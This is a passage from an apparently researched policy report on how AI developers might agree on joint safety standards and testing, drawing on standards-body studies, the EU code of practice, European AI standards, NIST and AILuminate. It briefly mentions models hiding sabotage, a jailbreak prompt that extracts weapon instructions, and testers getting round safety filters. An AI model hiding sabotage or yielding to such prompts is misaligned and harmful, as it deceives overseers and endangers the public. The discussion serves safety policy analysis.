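A neutral party can improve on this without knowing anything about the proposals by letting the sponsors argue for a while, so that weak proposals drop out, and then choosing at random between any that remain. The best time to step in is after about 14 months when the winner gets twice as much as the loser, and after about 18 months when the winner gets only 25% more. Weak proposals drop out faster in the second case, so the argument is worth continuing for longer. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that the neutral party could be a government agency with a deadline,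 a committee member with a deciding vote, or a customer large enough to settle the matter. A regulator could play this role for AI developers by promising to adopt whatever they agree on by a certain date and to choose for them if they fail to agree.

The model leaves out compromise and payments between the sponsors. It also assumes that both prefer either proposal to no standard. A developer that would most prefer no safety standard would never concede, and the talks would go on until the others gave up.

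Another weakness of the model is its assumption that a firm's patience depends only on the quality of its proposal. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so the process may favour large firms' proposals. A leading developer could outlast a smaller one like Cohere even if Cohere had the better test.

### How long standards take

Real standards bodies can be slow enough to make the model's delays seem plausible. In 1991 the International Electrotechnical Commission reported that a standard took 87 months on average. In its report for 1999 it claimed to have developed a fifth of its standards in less than three years, after industry asked it to work faster. The director of standards at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, complained in 2001 that the formal process could take up to 48 months. Farrell and Simcoe, who collected these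 figures, wrote in 2009 that most standards bodies still needed several years to produce a significant standard, despite new fast-track procedures.

These figures are old, but they give a sense of scale. If a standard took 87 months and came out in December 2026, work on it would have started in September 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3.

Taking part in standards bodies is also expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on salaries, travel and fees for each body it joins. Sun and Hewlett-Packard each belonged to more than 150 bodies in 2003, which at that rate would have cost each company more than $7.5 million a year. Companies with a strong interest in one technology are more willing to pay, so they tend to be overrepresented among the participants.

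An average duration can't separate delay caused by technical work from delay caused by disagreement over who gains (distributional conflict). The best evidence on this comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards and publishes its drafts and mailing lists.

At the IETF, anyone can submit a draft to a working group, which debates it by email and at three meetings a year. When the chair judges that the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning well over half of the active participants agree, the chair asks for final comments and passes the draft to a steering group. The steering group then asks the whole organisation for comments before it publishes the document. A single persistent objector can slow the process, and the IETF had no good way to tell such a person from someone with a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

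In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003. On average, a draft that became a standard took 774 days from first submission to final revision. The average rose from 490 days for drafts submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those submitted in 2001.

Academics and government researchers dominated the early IETF, but as the internet became commercial, the share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL brought rival proposals to a group on instant messaging while they were competing in the same market. Simcoe measured the change with his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations.

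Commercial groups might also have been slower because they had harder problems or more work. To test this, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same review, often in the same group, but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to block them. Heavy workloads should delay both kinds of document similarly, while fights over whose technology would win should delay standards more.

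Standards slowed down more than the comparison documents did. In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard relative to those documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which implies nearly eight extra months. Other methods also showed a relative slowdown, but its size varied.

| Simcoe's method | Extra days per percentage point |
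|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 |
| Only standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Similar documents, compared within the same working group | 5.4 |
| Allowing for authors who switch from one kind of document to the other | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, without the comparison documents | 4.2 |

Authors who meet fierce opposition can give up on a standard and publish the draft for information instead. This would put the most contested drafts in the comparison group and hide some of the conflict. To address this, Simcoe used the formal requirement words in each draft's first version, such as "must" and "shall", to estimate which kind of document its authors had intended. This method produced the 12.3-day estimate, which is the least precise.

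However, conflict explains only part of the slowdown. Standards took about 49 days longer each year, but the comparison documents, which companies had little reason to fight over, also took about 31 days longer each year. Together, the factors in Simcoe's main analysis account for only 18% of the variation in how long documents took.

The pattern across technologies makes his explanation more convincing. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were inventing new products. It was small or absent for the lower-level systems that carry data, which had stabilized before the commercial boom. The effect also grew over time.

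Simcoe found signs that trading concessions speeds up agreement. For drafts with an author from a university or non-profit organisation, the time gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider. Simcoe suggests this is because such authors can't offer to license a patent or support a company's proposal in another committee. The estimate fell to about three months and lost statistical significance when he compared documents within the same group, so this finding is much weaker than the one about commercial participation.

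The extra months were not necessarily wasted. In Simcoe's model, the technology improves while the committee argues, so some delay is worthwhile. Earlier versions of the study found that later documents cited standards more often if they had taken longer to agree on. The arguments may have improved those standards, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

### Does early agreement prevent later fights?

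Slow negotiation could still save time if it prevents later disputes. American regulators have tried this since the 1980s in a procedure called negotiated rulemaking. Normally an agency drafts a rule, publishes it for comment and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. In a negotiated rulemaking, a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff first tries to agree on the draft. Agreement must be unanimous unless the members unanimously choose a less strict standard for agreement. The agency then publishes the draft for comment as usual.

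Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. A Clinton administration review claimed that the procedure had saved the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) up to 18 months, though it also advised Congress not to set agencies deadlines shorter than two years.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked these promises against the record of all federal agencies. By the end of 1996, the agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, of which 35 had produced final rules and 19 were still under way. Agencies had abandoned the other 13, some before the talks started, some before the committee had tried to reach even a limited agreement, and some because they dropped the rule altogether. The 35 completed rules made up 0.07% of all the final rules that agencies issued over the period, so officials did not treat the procedure as a general remedy for delay.

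Negotiated rules took as long as ordinary ones or longer, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998), a news report on the findings. Coglianese found that opponents had challenged 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules.

Twelve rules are a small sample. If each had a one-in-four chance of being challenged in court, six or more challenges would happen about 5% of the time by luck. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate. If it picked the most contentious ones, they would probably have been slow and drawn lawsuits under any procedure, but the figures understate how badly the procedure performed if the EPA picked rules where agreement looked likely.

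Coglianese suggested that negotiation might backfire because it "adds new sources of conflict and raises unrealistic expectations about what participants can gain". For example, the parties can argue over who joins the committee or whether the final rule matches what the committee agreed. A group that has spent a year negotiating may also resent a late change that it would otherwise have accepted.

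Coglianese recognised that negotiated rulemaking can be judged by more than how long it takes and how many lawsuits follow. He cited Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein's interviews with participants in EPA rulemakings. Among those interviewed about negotiated rulemakings, 85% thought the benefits had at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% for ordinary rulemakings. The difference was not statistically significant, so even the participants' own accounts show no clear advantage for negotiation.

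Philip Harter, a lawyer who had argued in 1982 that negotiation could make rulemaking quicker and cheaper, defended negotiated rulemaking, and Coglianese (2001) replied to him in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, the procedure has had support from both parties, but doubts remain about whether it speeds up rules or reduces litigation. The record doesn't show that negotiation slows rulemaking, because there are few cases and because of how agencies selected them. But it gives AI developers little reason to expect that avoiding later disputes will make up for months of consultation.

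### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Buchanan and Tullock thought that small groups could often reach unanimity with reasonable effort, which suggests that three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could agree faster than an IETF working group. But a few equally strong rivals can also deadlock. In Simcoe's model, a company's proposal has a one-in-three chance of winning against two competitors but only a one-in-20 chance against 19, so a company with fewer competitors has much more reason to hold out. The three companies may therefore agree quickly where none of them has a preferred approach and get stuck where each has already built its own test.

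Simcoe suggests that companies turn to consortia run by a handful of large firms, such as the one behind Bluetooth, because it is hard to combine open participation and consensus with speed. The standards body that the three AI companies are planning could also gain speed by staying small. But smaller developers without a vote would bear burdens that the members don't consider, and they might bring their objections to regulators or the courts.

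The early IETF, with its academics and government researchers, is a poor guide to how fast leading AI developers could agree, because they all have commercial stakes. The later IETF is a closer comparison. A developer has a vested interest in any test that its models already pass, and in any threshold that its rivals will reach first. Safety standards may still be easier to compromise on than message formats. Two companies that want to raise the alarm at scores of 20% and 40% can settle on 30%, but two incompatible message formats have no midpoint. Developers can also standardize only what they agree on, as standards bodies do when they allow "vendor specific options". They might, for instance, agree on which dangers to test for while each keeps its own thresholds.

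A more serious difference is that compatibility standards largely enforce themselves, because a company that ignores one makes a product that doesn't work with anyone else's. Ignoring a safety standard may instead save a company money and let it release its model sooner. Simcoe chose compatibility standards partly because they let him study delay without having to consider enforcement, and he warns that the main difficulty with codes of conduct and certification may be compliance rather than delay. The time it takes to sign a safety standard could therefore understate its transaction costs. Developers might also agree on a rule quickly because none of them expects to have to follow it.

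AI also changes much faster than the technologies in these studies. At the IETF's average of 774 days, a test that developers began discussing when GPT-4o was new would have become a standard well after GPT-5 had replaced it. In the attrition model, faster change makes companies concede sooner because they lose more by waiting. But Simcoe found that the conflicts that slowed the IETF most were in the areas where companies were innovating fastest. A standard for how to run and report tests would probably stay useful longer than one that names particular questions or scores, and companies would have less to fight about because it would create fewer winners and losers.

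Developers can reverse some safety standards more easily than others. Companies build products around a compatibility standard and would have to replace or adapt them if it changed, so they have good reason to fight over the first version. A safety test mostly affects the next model, and developers can change it for the one after. If they agreed in advance that a test would expire after a year, each would lose less by compromising. But revising a threshold for releasing dangerous models cannot undo the harm from a model it wrongly let through. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, developers could let a simple majority adopt a trial test but should require agreement from more than a simple majority before relaxing a limit on dangerous models.

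## How long have AI codes and standards taken, and what did wide consultation add?

Four recent efforts to write common rules or tests for AI have enough recorded dates to compare with those older records. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the same law. The first they finished, EN 18286, covers quality management within a company. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. AILuminate is a safety test that companies and researchers built through MLCommons, an industry consortium.

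| | EU code | EN 18286 | NIST framework | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2024 | May 2023 | July 2021 | October 2023 |
| Planned end | 2 May 2025 | April 2025 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 |
| Actual end | 10 July 2025 | July 2026 | 26 January 2023 | December 2024 |
| Time taken | 12 months | 38 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| Participants | More than 1,400 | Experts from 34 national bodies | More than 240 organisations | Companies, universities and civil society |
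| Earlier versions | Three drafts | One draft for public comment | Concept paper and two drafts | One trial version |
| Who decided | 13 appointed experts, then EU approval | National standards bodies | NIST | MLCommons and its working group |
| Legal effect | A recognised way to show compliance | Presumed compliance with one article | None | None |

The two efforts tied to the AI Act missed their deadlines, while the other two finished roughly on time. Four cases are too few to establish that legal force causes delay, especially as the documents are so different. NIST wrote voluntary guidance, whereas a European standard has to be precise enough for a regulator to tell whether a company has met it. Such a standard would take longer to write even if everyone agreed.

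### Writing the EU code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the code was due three months earlier. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called that timeline very ambitious when the first draft appeared.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to write the text. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By the end, the Commission had counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

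None of these participants had a veto, so the experts could read an objection, disagree with it and continue. In return, developers were free not to sign.

The process still took a great deal of other people's time. If each submission took two working days to prepare, the total would be more than 14 years of one person's work. The process was also hurried. The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and their second on 19 December, which gave them five weeks to collect comments and rewrite the text (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and written comments were due on 30 March. A company with a policy department can meet such deadlines more easily than a charity with one person working on AI.

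Developers also had separate workshops with the working groups' chairs, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's online guide, *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*. Under the law itself, the AI Office may invite developers to participate, while civil society and academics "may support the process", according to the article reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the largest companies had privileged access. The drafters needed to hear from developers, who know best what a proposed test would involve, but they could have published full records of the workshops so that others could respond to what the companies had said.

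The final code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late but 23 days before the duties took effect. The AI Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by then. This arrangement is close to what Farrell and Simcoe recommended, a neutral party with a deadline, and it probably discouraged anyone from holding out much longer.

### What changed between the drafts

One safety provision lists the large-scale dangers, or systemic risks, that developers of the most capable models must assess. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, manipulation, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final code narrows the list that every signatory must assess to the first four, which gives companies less to test. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights,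 but they have more discretion in identifying these.

The rules on outside testing changed too. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 safety commitments, including one on independent assessors. The final code has ten, summarized in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and none is devoted to outside evaluation. The rules on model evaluation still require it, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

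These edits followed consultation, but the drafts don't show which comments, if any, led to each one. Any of them could have resulted from lobbying, good advice from an academic or the experts' own second thoughts.

A third provision, Commitment 8 of the final code, requires developers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The drafters did not settle what this meant, and more than a year after publication, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working it out with a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. Publishing quickly seems to have shifted some of the drafters' work to the people who interpret the text.

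The code also avoids one of the hardest questions, which is when a model becomes too dangerous to release. According to IAPP, the safety chapter requires developers to describe their criteria for accepting risk and estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier. Each developer sets its own tiers and criteria. Rivals therefore only had to agree on a common procedure, which must have made the 12-month process much easier.

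### Who signed and what has happened since

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Anthropic also signed, as did Cohere, whose chief executive has warned about large labs writing the rules for everyone. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation.

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company must still comply with the law on transparency and copyright, but by its own methods. Dividing the code into chapters therefore gained a safety signatory that a single document might have lost. The European Commission's list shrank from 28 full signatories in an earlier copy to 21 in a later one, but those that disappeared were small organisations. Neither copy includes a Chinese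 developer.

Signing was attractive partly because the Commission promised signatories simpler supervision. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In terms of the joining condition, these promises raised the benefit of joining and reduced legal exposure. Developers negotiating privately can't offer each other anything similar.

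The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies. Some questions concerned independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents.

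Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on a model's actual use could inform risk assessments. It also said developers could use the code's marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

It is hard to say how much the code has improved safety. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed it and are implementing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The drafting process settled what developers should do, but the cost of checking compliance has only begun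 to appear.

### Why the European standards ran late

The AI Act also covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For these, the Commission relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at its request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

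Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up an AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the Commission's formal request to 22 May 2023. The first deadline was April 2025, according to a presentation in the records of the Council of the EU. That month, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

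Part of the problem was that JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing work. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall purpose differ from those of the AI Act. The committee had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies, citing Europe's specific needs, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). An ETUC representative leads the committee's work on including a wide range of participants.

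The law was also changing while the committee worked. The Commission made its request before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and amended that request in 2025. In February of that year, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover.

Staffing made matters worse. According to the Council presentation, the committee attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, also mentions the standards bodies' limited resources. Wide participation brought in more knowledge of AI, but also more people who had to learn the drafting procedure.

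### Speeding up the standards

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Their boards then decided that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups could still comment before the drafts went out for public consultation. If the national bodies responded favourably to that consultation, the committee could skip the final vote and save any remaining comments for the next edition. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards were meant to be ready by the last quarter of 2026.

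Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. Their objection is reasonable, because a small group can settle a disputed requirement before most participants see the text. But the boards kept the public consultation, where people outside the committee can object.

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. Public consultation ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the approval stage closed on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July. The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

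The others are further behind. The draft on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was due to go out for comment on 12 February 2025 but was not released until 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out that May. The remaining standards are now expected by early 2027, according to WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), so the accelerated schedule has slipped too.

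The EU changed the law's timetable to allow time for the standards. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the standards and guidelines should be ready before the rules applied (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). A law adopted in June 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

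This delay could have lasting effects because systems already on the market when the rules begin generally don't have to comply unless someone modifies them significantly. Critics quoted by Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, fear that companies will rush risky products to market before the new dates, and that some of those products will never have to comply.

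JTC 21's delay is less striking given how long European standards usually take. The average is six years, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut it to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. EN 18286 took a little over three years. The original request allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards on a new subject, and that deadline may have been unrealistic.

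### Two processes that finished on time

Congress directed NIST to write its framework, and the agency asked the public for ideas in July 2021. Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) reported an official's estimate that the first version could appear by the end of 2022. By December 2021 the target was early 2023, according to NIST (2021), and the agency met it. Before releasing the first version, NIST published a concept paper and two drafts and held three rounds of workshops.

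More than 240 organisations contributed to NIST's framework, according to MeriTalk. NIST calls the process consensus-driven, but the consensus was looser than at ISO because NIST wrote the text and no company could block its publication. Companies also had little reason to block it, since the framework is voluntary and sets no score that a model has to reach. It gives organisations a common way to describe and manage risks, and leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

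AILuminate is closer to what rival developers would need, because its results can make one company's model look worse than another's. MLCommons announced the working group in October 2023. It listed members from Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm, as well as from universities and civil society, but did not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

MLCommons began with a deliberately incomplete test. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented version 0.5 in April 2024. That version covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and it defined 13 categories of hazard but had tests for only seven. This let the group publish what was ready without waiting for the rest. Version 1.0 followed in December, and *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reported the addition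 of French two months later.

The design also gave companies less to disagree about. AILuminate gives each model one of five grades, from poor to excellent, largely by comparing it with reference models. MLCommons did not have to decide how safe a model must be before release, and a poor grade has no automatic consequence. The test mostly concerns everyday misuse, such as requests for help with violent crime, so companies could take part without revealing much about their most advanced capabilities.

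### How much of the delay came from rivalry?

For EN 18286, about 29 months passed between the Commission's request and the start of public consultation. Consultation took another three months, and approval and publication took about six more. The Commission then needed up to four months to complete its legal review and cite the standard. Most of the delay therefore came from deciding what to write and agreeing on a draft.

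Drafting took up only part of those 29 months. JTC 21 had adopted EN 18286 as a project by about September 2024, more than a year after the request. The standard took roughly two years from then, close to the IETF's average of 774 days. CEN and CENELEC work in English, French and German, but the published dates do not show how much of the time went to translation.

The public explanations are mainly technical difficulty, inexperience, scarce staff and the need for consensus. The need for consensus could hide rivalry. There is less reason to suspect rivalry in a quality management standard, which doesn't favour one company's technology, than in a test that ranks models. For the EU code, the clearest signs of conflict are Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's partial signature. Neither explains the ten-week delay, because a company that disliked the text could decline to sign.

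The contribution of wide consultation is almost as hard to measure, but there are concrete examples. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, joined JTC 21's work in March 2026 and proposed definitions and test methods for watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. It is concerned about journalists and others who need to be able to prove where a video came from. A committee of AI companies might have overlooked their needs or given them less weight.

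Taking part is expensive for such organisations. ETUC (2026) complained that only professional standards writers can afford it, and that the confederation doesn't have the 34 experts it would need to lobby every national body before a vote. The EU gives four groups representing small firms, consumers, environmentalists and workers a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. Without that subsidy, the participants would probably be mainly companies.

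Sources also disagree about who takes part in JTC 21. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. WITNESS says the overwhelming majority of people at the meetings are company representatives. Both could be right if companies' experts attend more often, but outsiders can't check because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents private and, under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identities or employers.

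Without those records, nobody outside JTC 21 can study its delays as Simcoe studied the IETF's. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If these bodies publish their minutes and name their experts' employers, researchers could test whether the drafts that commercial rivals cared about most also took longest.

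## How does commercial secrecy raise the cost of joint testing?

Developers who test each other's models have to expose parts of their products and methods, while members of a standards committee mostly argue over documents. Each developer has to decide how much to reveal before it knows what it will get in return. In the joining condition, secrecy raises the expected loss from leaks, *l*. It also raises the negotiating cost, *c*, because each secret may need its own clause, and lowers the benefit, *b*, when the only way to protect a secret is to leave out a test.

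### Arrow's disclosure problem

Information is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers can't know what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Sellers could avoid this problem if they could control how others use information after seeing it. Arrow thought the law could give them only some of this control, because it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar information. Using information also reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

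Suppose developer A has an unpublished test that catches models hiding sabotage, and offers it to developer B in exchange for one of B's tests. A first describes only the test's purpose, but B can't tell whether the test is better than its own, so it asks for sample tasks. After seeing ten, B's researchers understand the idea and can write a hundred more, so B has little reason to give A anything valuable in return. If A refuses to show any samples, B has to guess whether the test is worth trading for.

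Arrow suggested that buyers in this position might go by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of unpublished tests are worth $2 million to a rival and the rest are worth $200,000. The average is $650,000, so B will offer no more than that. A developer that wants at least $1 million for a good test will keep it. Only the poor tests are then for sale, and B should lower its offer to $200,000. In a swap, both sides face this problem, and both may hold back their best work.

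Sharing a dangerous finding also carries a security risk. If A discovers a prompt that gets its own model to explain how to make a weapon, and suspects that it works on B's model too, A may be glad to warn B without charge. But a useful warning includes a working attack on A's own model, perhaps before A has fixed it. A vague warning is safer, but B's engineers can do little with it.

Researchers can sometimes prove a finding without explaining it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is very easy to verify, because anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers secret keys. Sharing the code reveals the attack, but a cautious discoverer could instead break a key chosen by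 a doubter. This works less well for a flaw in a rival's model, because the tester has to send the prompt to the rival's servers, where the rival can record it.

Arrow also saw an advantage in leaks. Once information exists, society gains most if everyone can use it freely, although having to give it away discourages people from producing it. A leaked safety test therefore hurts the developer that wrote it but may benefit the public, provided the leak doesn't spoil the test or help attackers.

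### What each side could reveal

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect the privacy of testers as well as model owners, and that current methods are particularly poor at protecting testers. With ordinary API access, for example, the owner can log every question while the tester sees only the answers.

| Secret | Who could lose it | Contract term it may add | Testing it may remove |
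|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | Company under test | Testers may use only models already on sale | Tests that could stop a dangerous release |
| Reasoning text | Company under test | Testers see answers only | Checks on why a model behaved well |
| Safeguards | Company under test | Named accounts, and notice before anyone publishes a way round a filter | Tests with the filters off |
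| Answers that could train a rival's model | Company under test | No training on the answers, and deletion afterwards | Later checks of surprising results |
| Test questions | Tester | No logging of the questions or training on them | The best questions, if the tester holds them back |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Tester | Limits on who may read the prompts | Tests of the most a model can do |
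| Dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack a power grid | Tester | Vetting of everyone who reads the material | Detailed tests of hacking and weapons |

Reasoning text is valuable because a competitor can train its own model to imitate it, which helps explain why Anthropic had to do without it in 2025. Test questions lose their value if they enter a model's training data, because the model may then score well from having already seen them. This can happen by accident when a company trains on logs that contain the questions, so a tester has reason to worry even about an honest rival.

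Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability are sensitive because they can also improve a product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a good measure of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants to develop that ability a score to aim for.

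### Steelmakers who shared without contracts

Competitors sometimes give each other valuable know-how without involving a lawyer. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes how engineers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, helped engineers at competing mills with technical problems.

About 40 companies ran minimills at the time. Von Hippel chose the four largest and six others at random, and interviewed, mostly by telephone, managers who knew the production process. He asked what know-how each company had developed that rivals might want, whether it traded that know-how, with whom, and what it held back. Some managers named another company, Quanex, as an exception, so he added it to the study.

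All ten of the original companies routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Quanex did not trade. It believed it had nothing to learn from the minimills and saw its real competitors as specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal.

The engineers were careful to hold back anything vital to their own company, and they helped people who seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept accounts, but those who received help felt obliged to return it, and senior managers knew of the practice and approved. Mistakes still happened. One company was earning an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape (for comparison, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make in 1981). It lost the extra income when its production staff explained the method to a competitor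 at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Trading favours largely avoids Arrow's problem, because an engineer can try the advice and see what it was worth before returning a favour of roughly similar value. Each favour is small, so someone who never returns one gains little and loses access to future help. Transaction costs are also low because the engineers decide for themselves whether to help, without formal valuations or management approval.

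In von Hippel's model of know-how exchanges, two companies each know something the other doesn't. A company earns *R* from each piece of know-how that both companies have, and an extra Δ*R* if only it has that know-how. If the companies swap, each earns 2*R*. If neither shares, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. Swapping is therefore better for both when *R* is greater than Δ*R*. With invented values of $3 million for *R* and $1 million for Δ*R*, each earns $6 million by swapping and $4 million by not sharing. If Δ*R* were $5 million, each would earn $8 million by not sharing.

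Even when both companies gain from swapping know-how, one can earn more by taking the other's and giving nothing back. It then earns 2*R* + Δ*R*, or $7 million in the first example, and its partner earns only $3 million. The companies share anyway because they expect to need each other again.

The value of keeping know-how exclusive can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared most know-how freely, but stopped sharing anything relevant as a competition for a large government contract approached and started again after the award. A competent rival could have worked out most of the same solutions, but not in time to bid.

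Von Hippel could check claims about who had invented something by asking other companies, but he had to take the interviewees' word about trading. Their separate accounts were very similar, which is reassuring. In less thorough interviews in other industries, trading seemed widespread among makers of aerospace equipment and wood panels, but rare or absent among makers of powdered metal parts and an enzyme called klenow. Engineers in those industries are presumably friendly too, so the kind of know-how and the kind of competition probably matter more.

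### Would AI developers do the same?

Some safety-testing know-how resembles that of the minimills. In the 2025 exercise, an engineer at the other company might have spotted Anthropic's tool-format problem or OpenAI's grading errors in an afternoon. Sharing such advice gives up almost no competitive advantage, and a formal contract for it would cost more than the advice is worth.

The comparison is weaker for anything that could improve a model. Leading developers release new models so often that they are nearly always in the position of aerospace companies before a bid. A technique that gives one of them a two-month lead may be too valuable to share, even if every rival would eventually discover it. The minimills also traded only with companies that could offer something in return, and on those terms a small developer would have few partners. Finally, a steelmaker could try out a tip the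 next day, but a developer may never see the benefit of advice that prevents a rare failure, so it won't know how large a favour it owes.

Safety information may be an exception, because rivals can gain from sharing it. Von Hippel's example is chemical companies telling each other about the hazards of dioxin. An accident at one AI developer could likewise bring tighter regulation for all of them. But it could also send that developer's customers to its competitors, which weakens the incentive to warn a rival.

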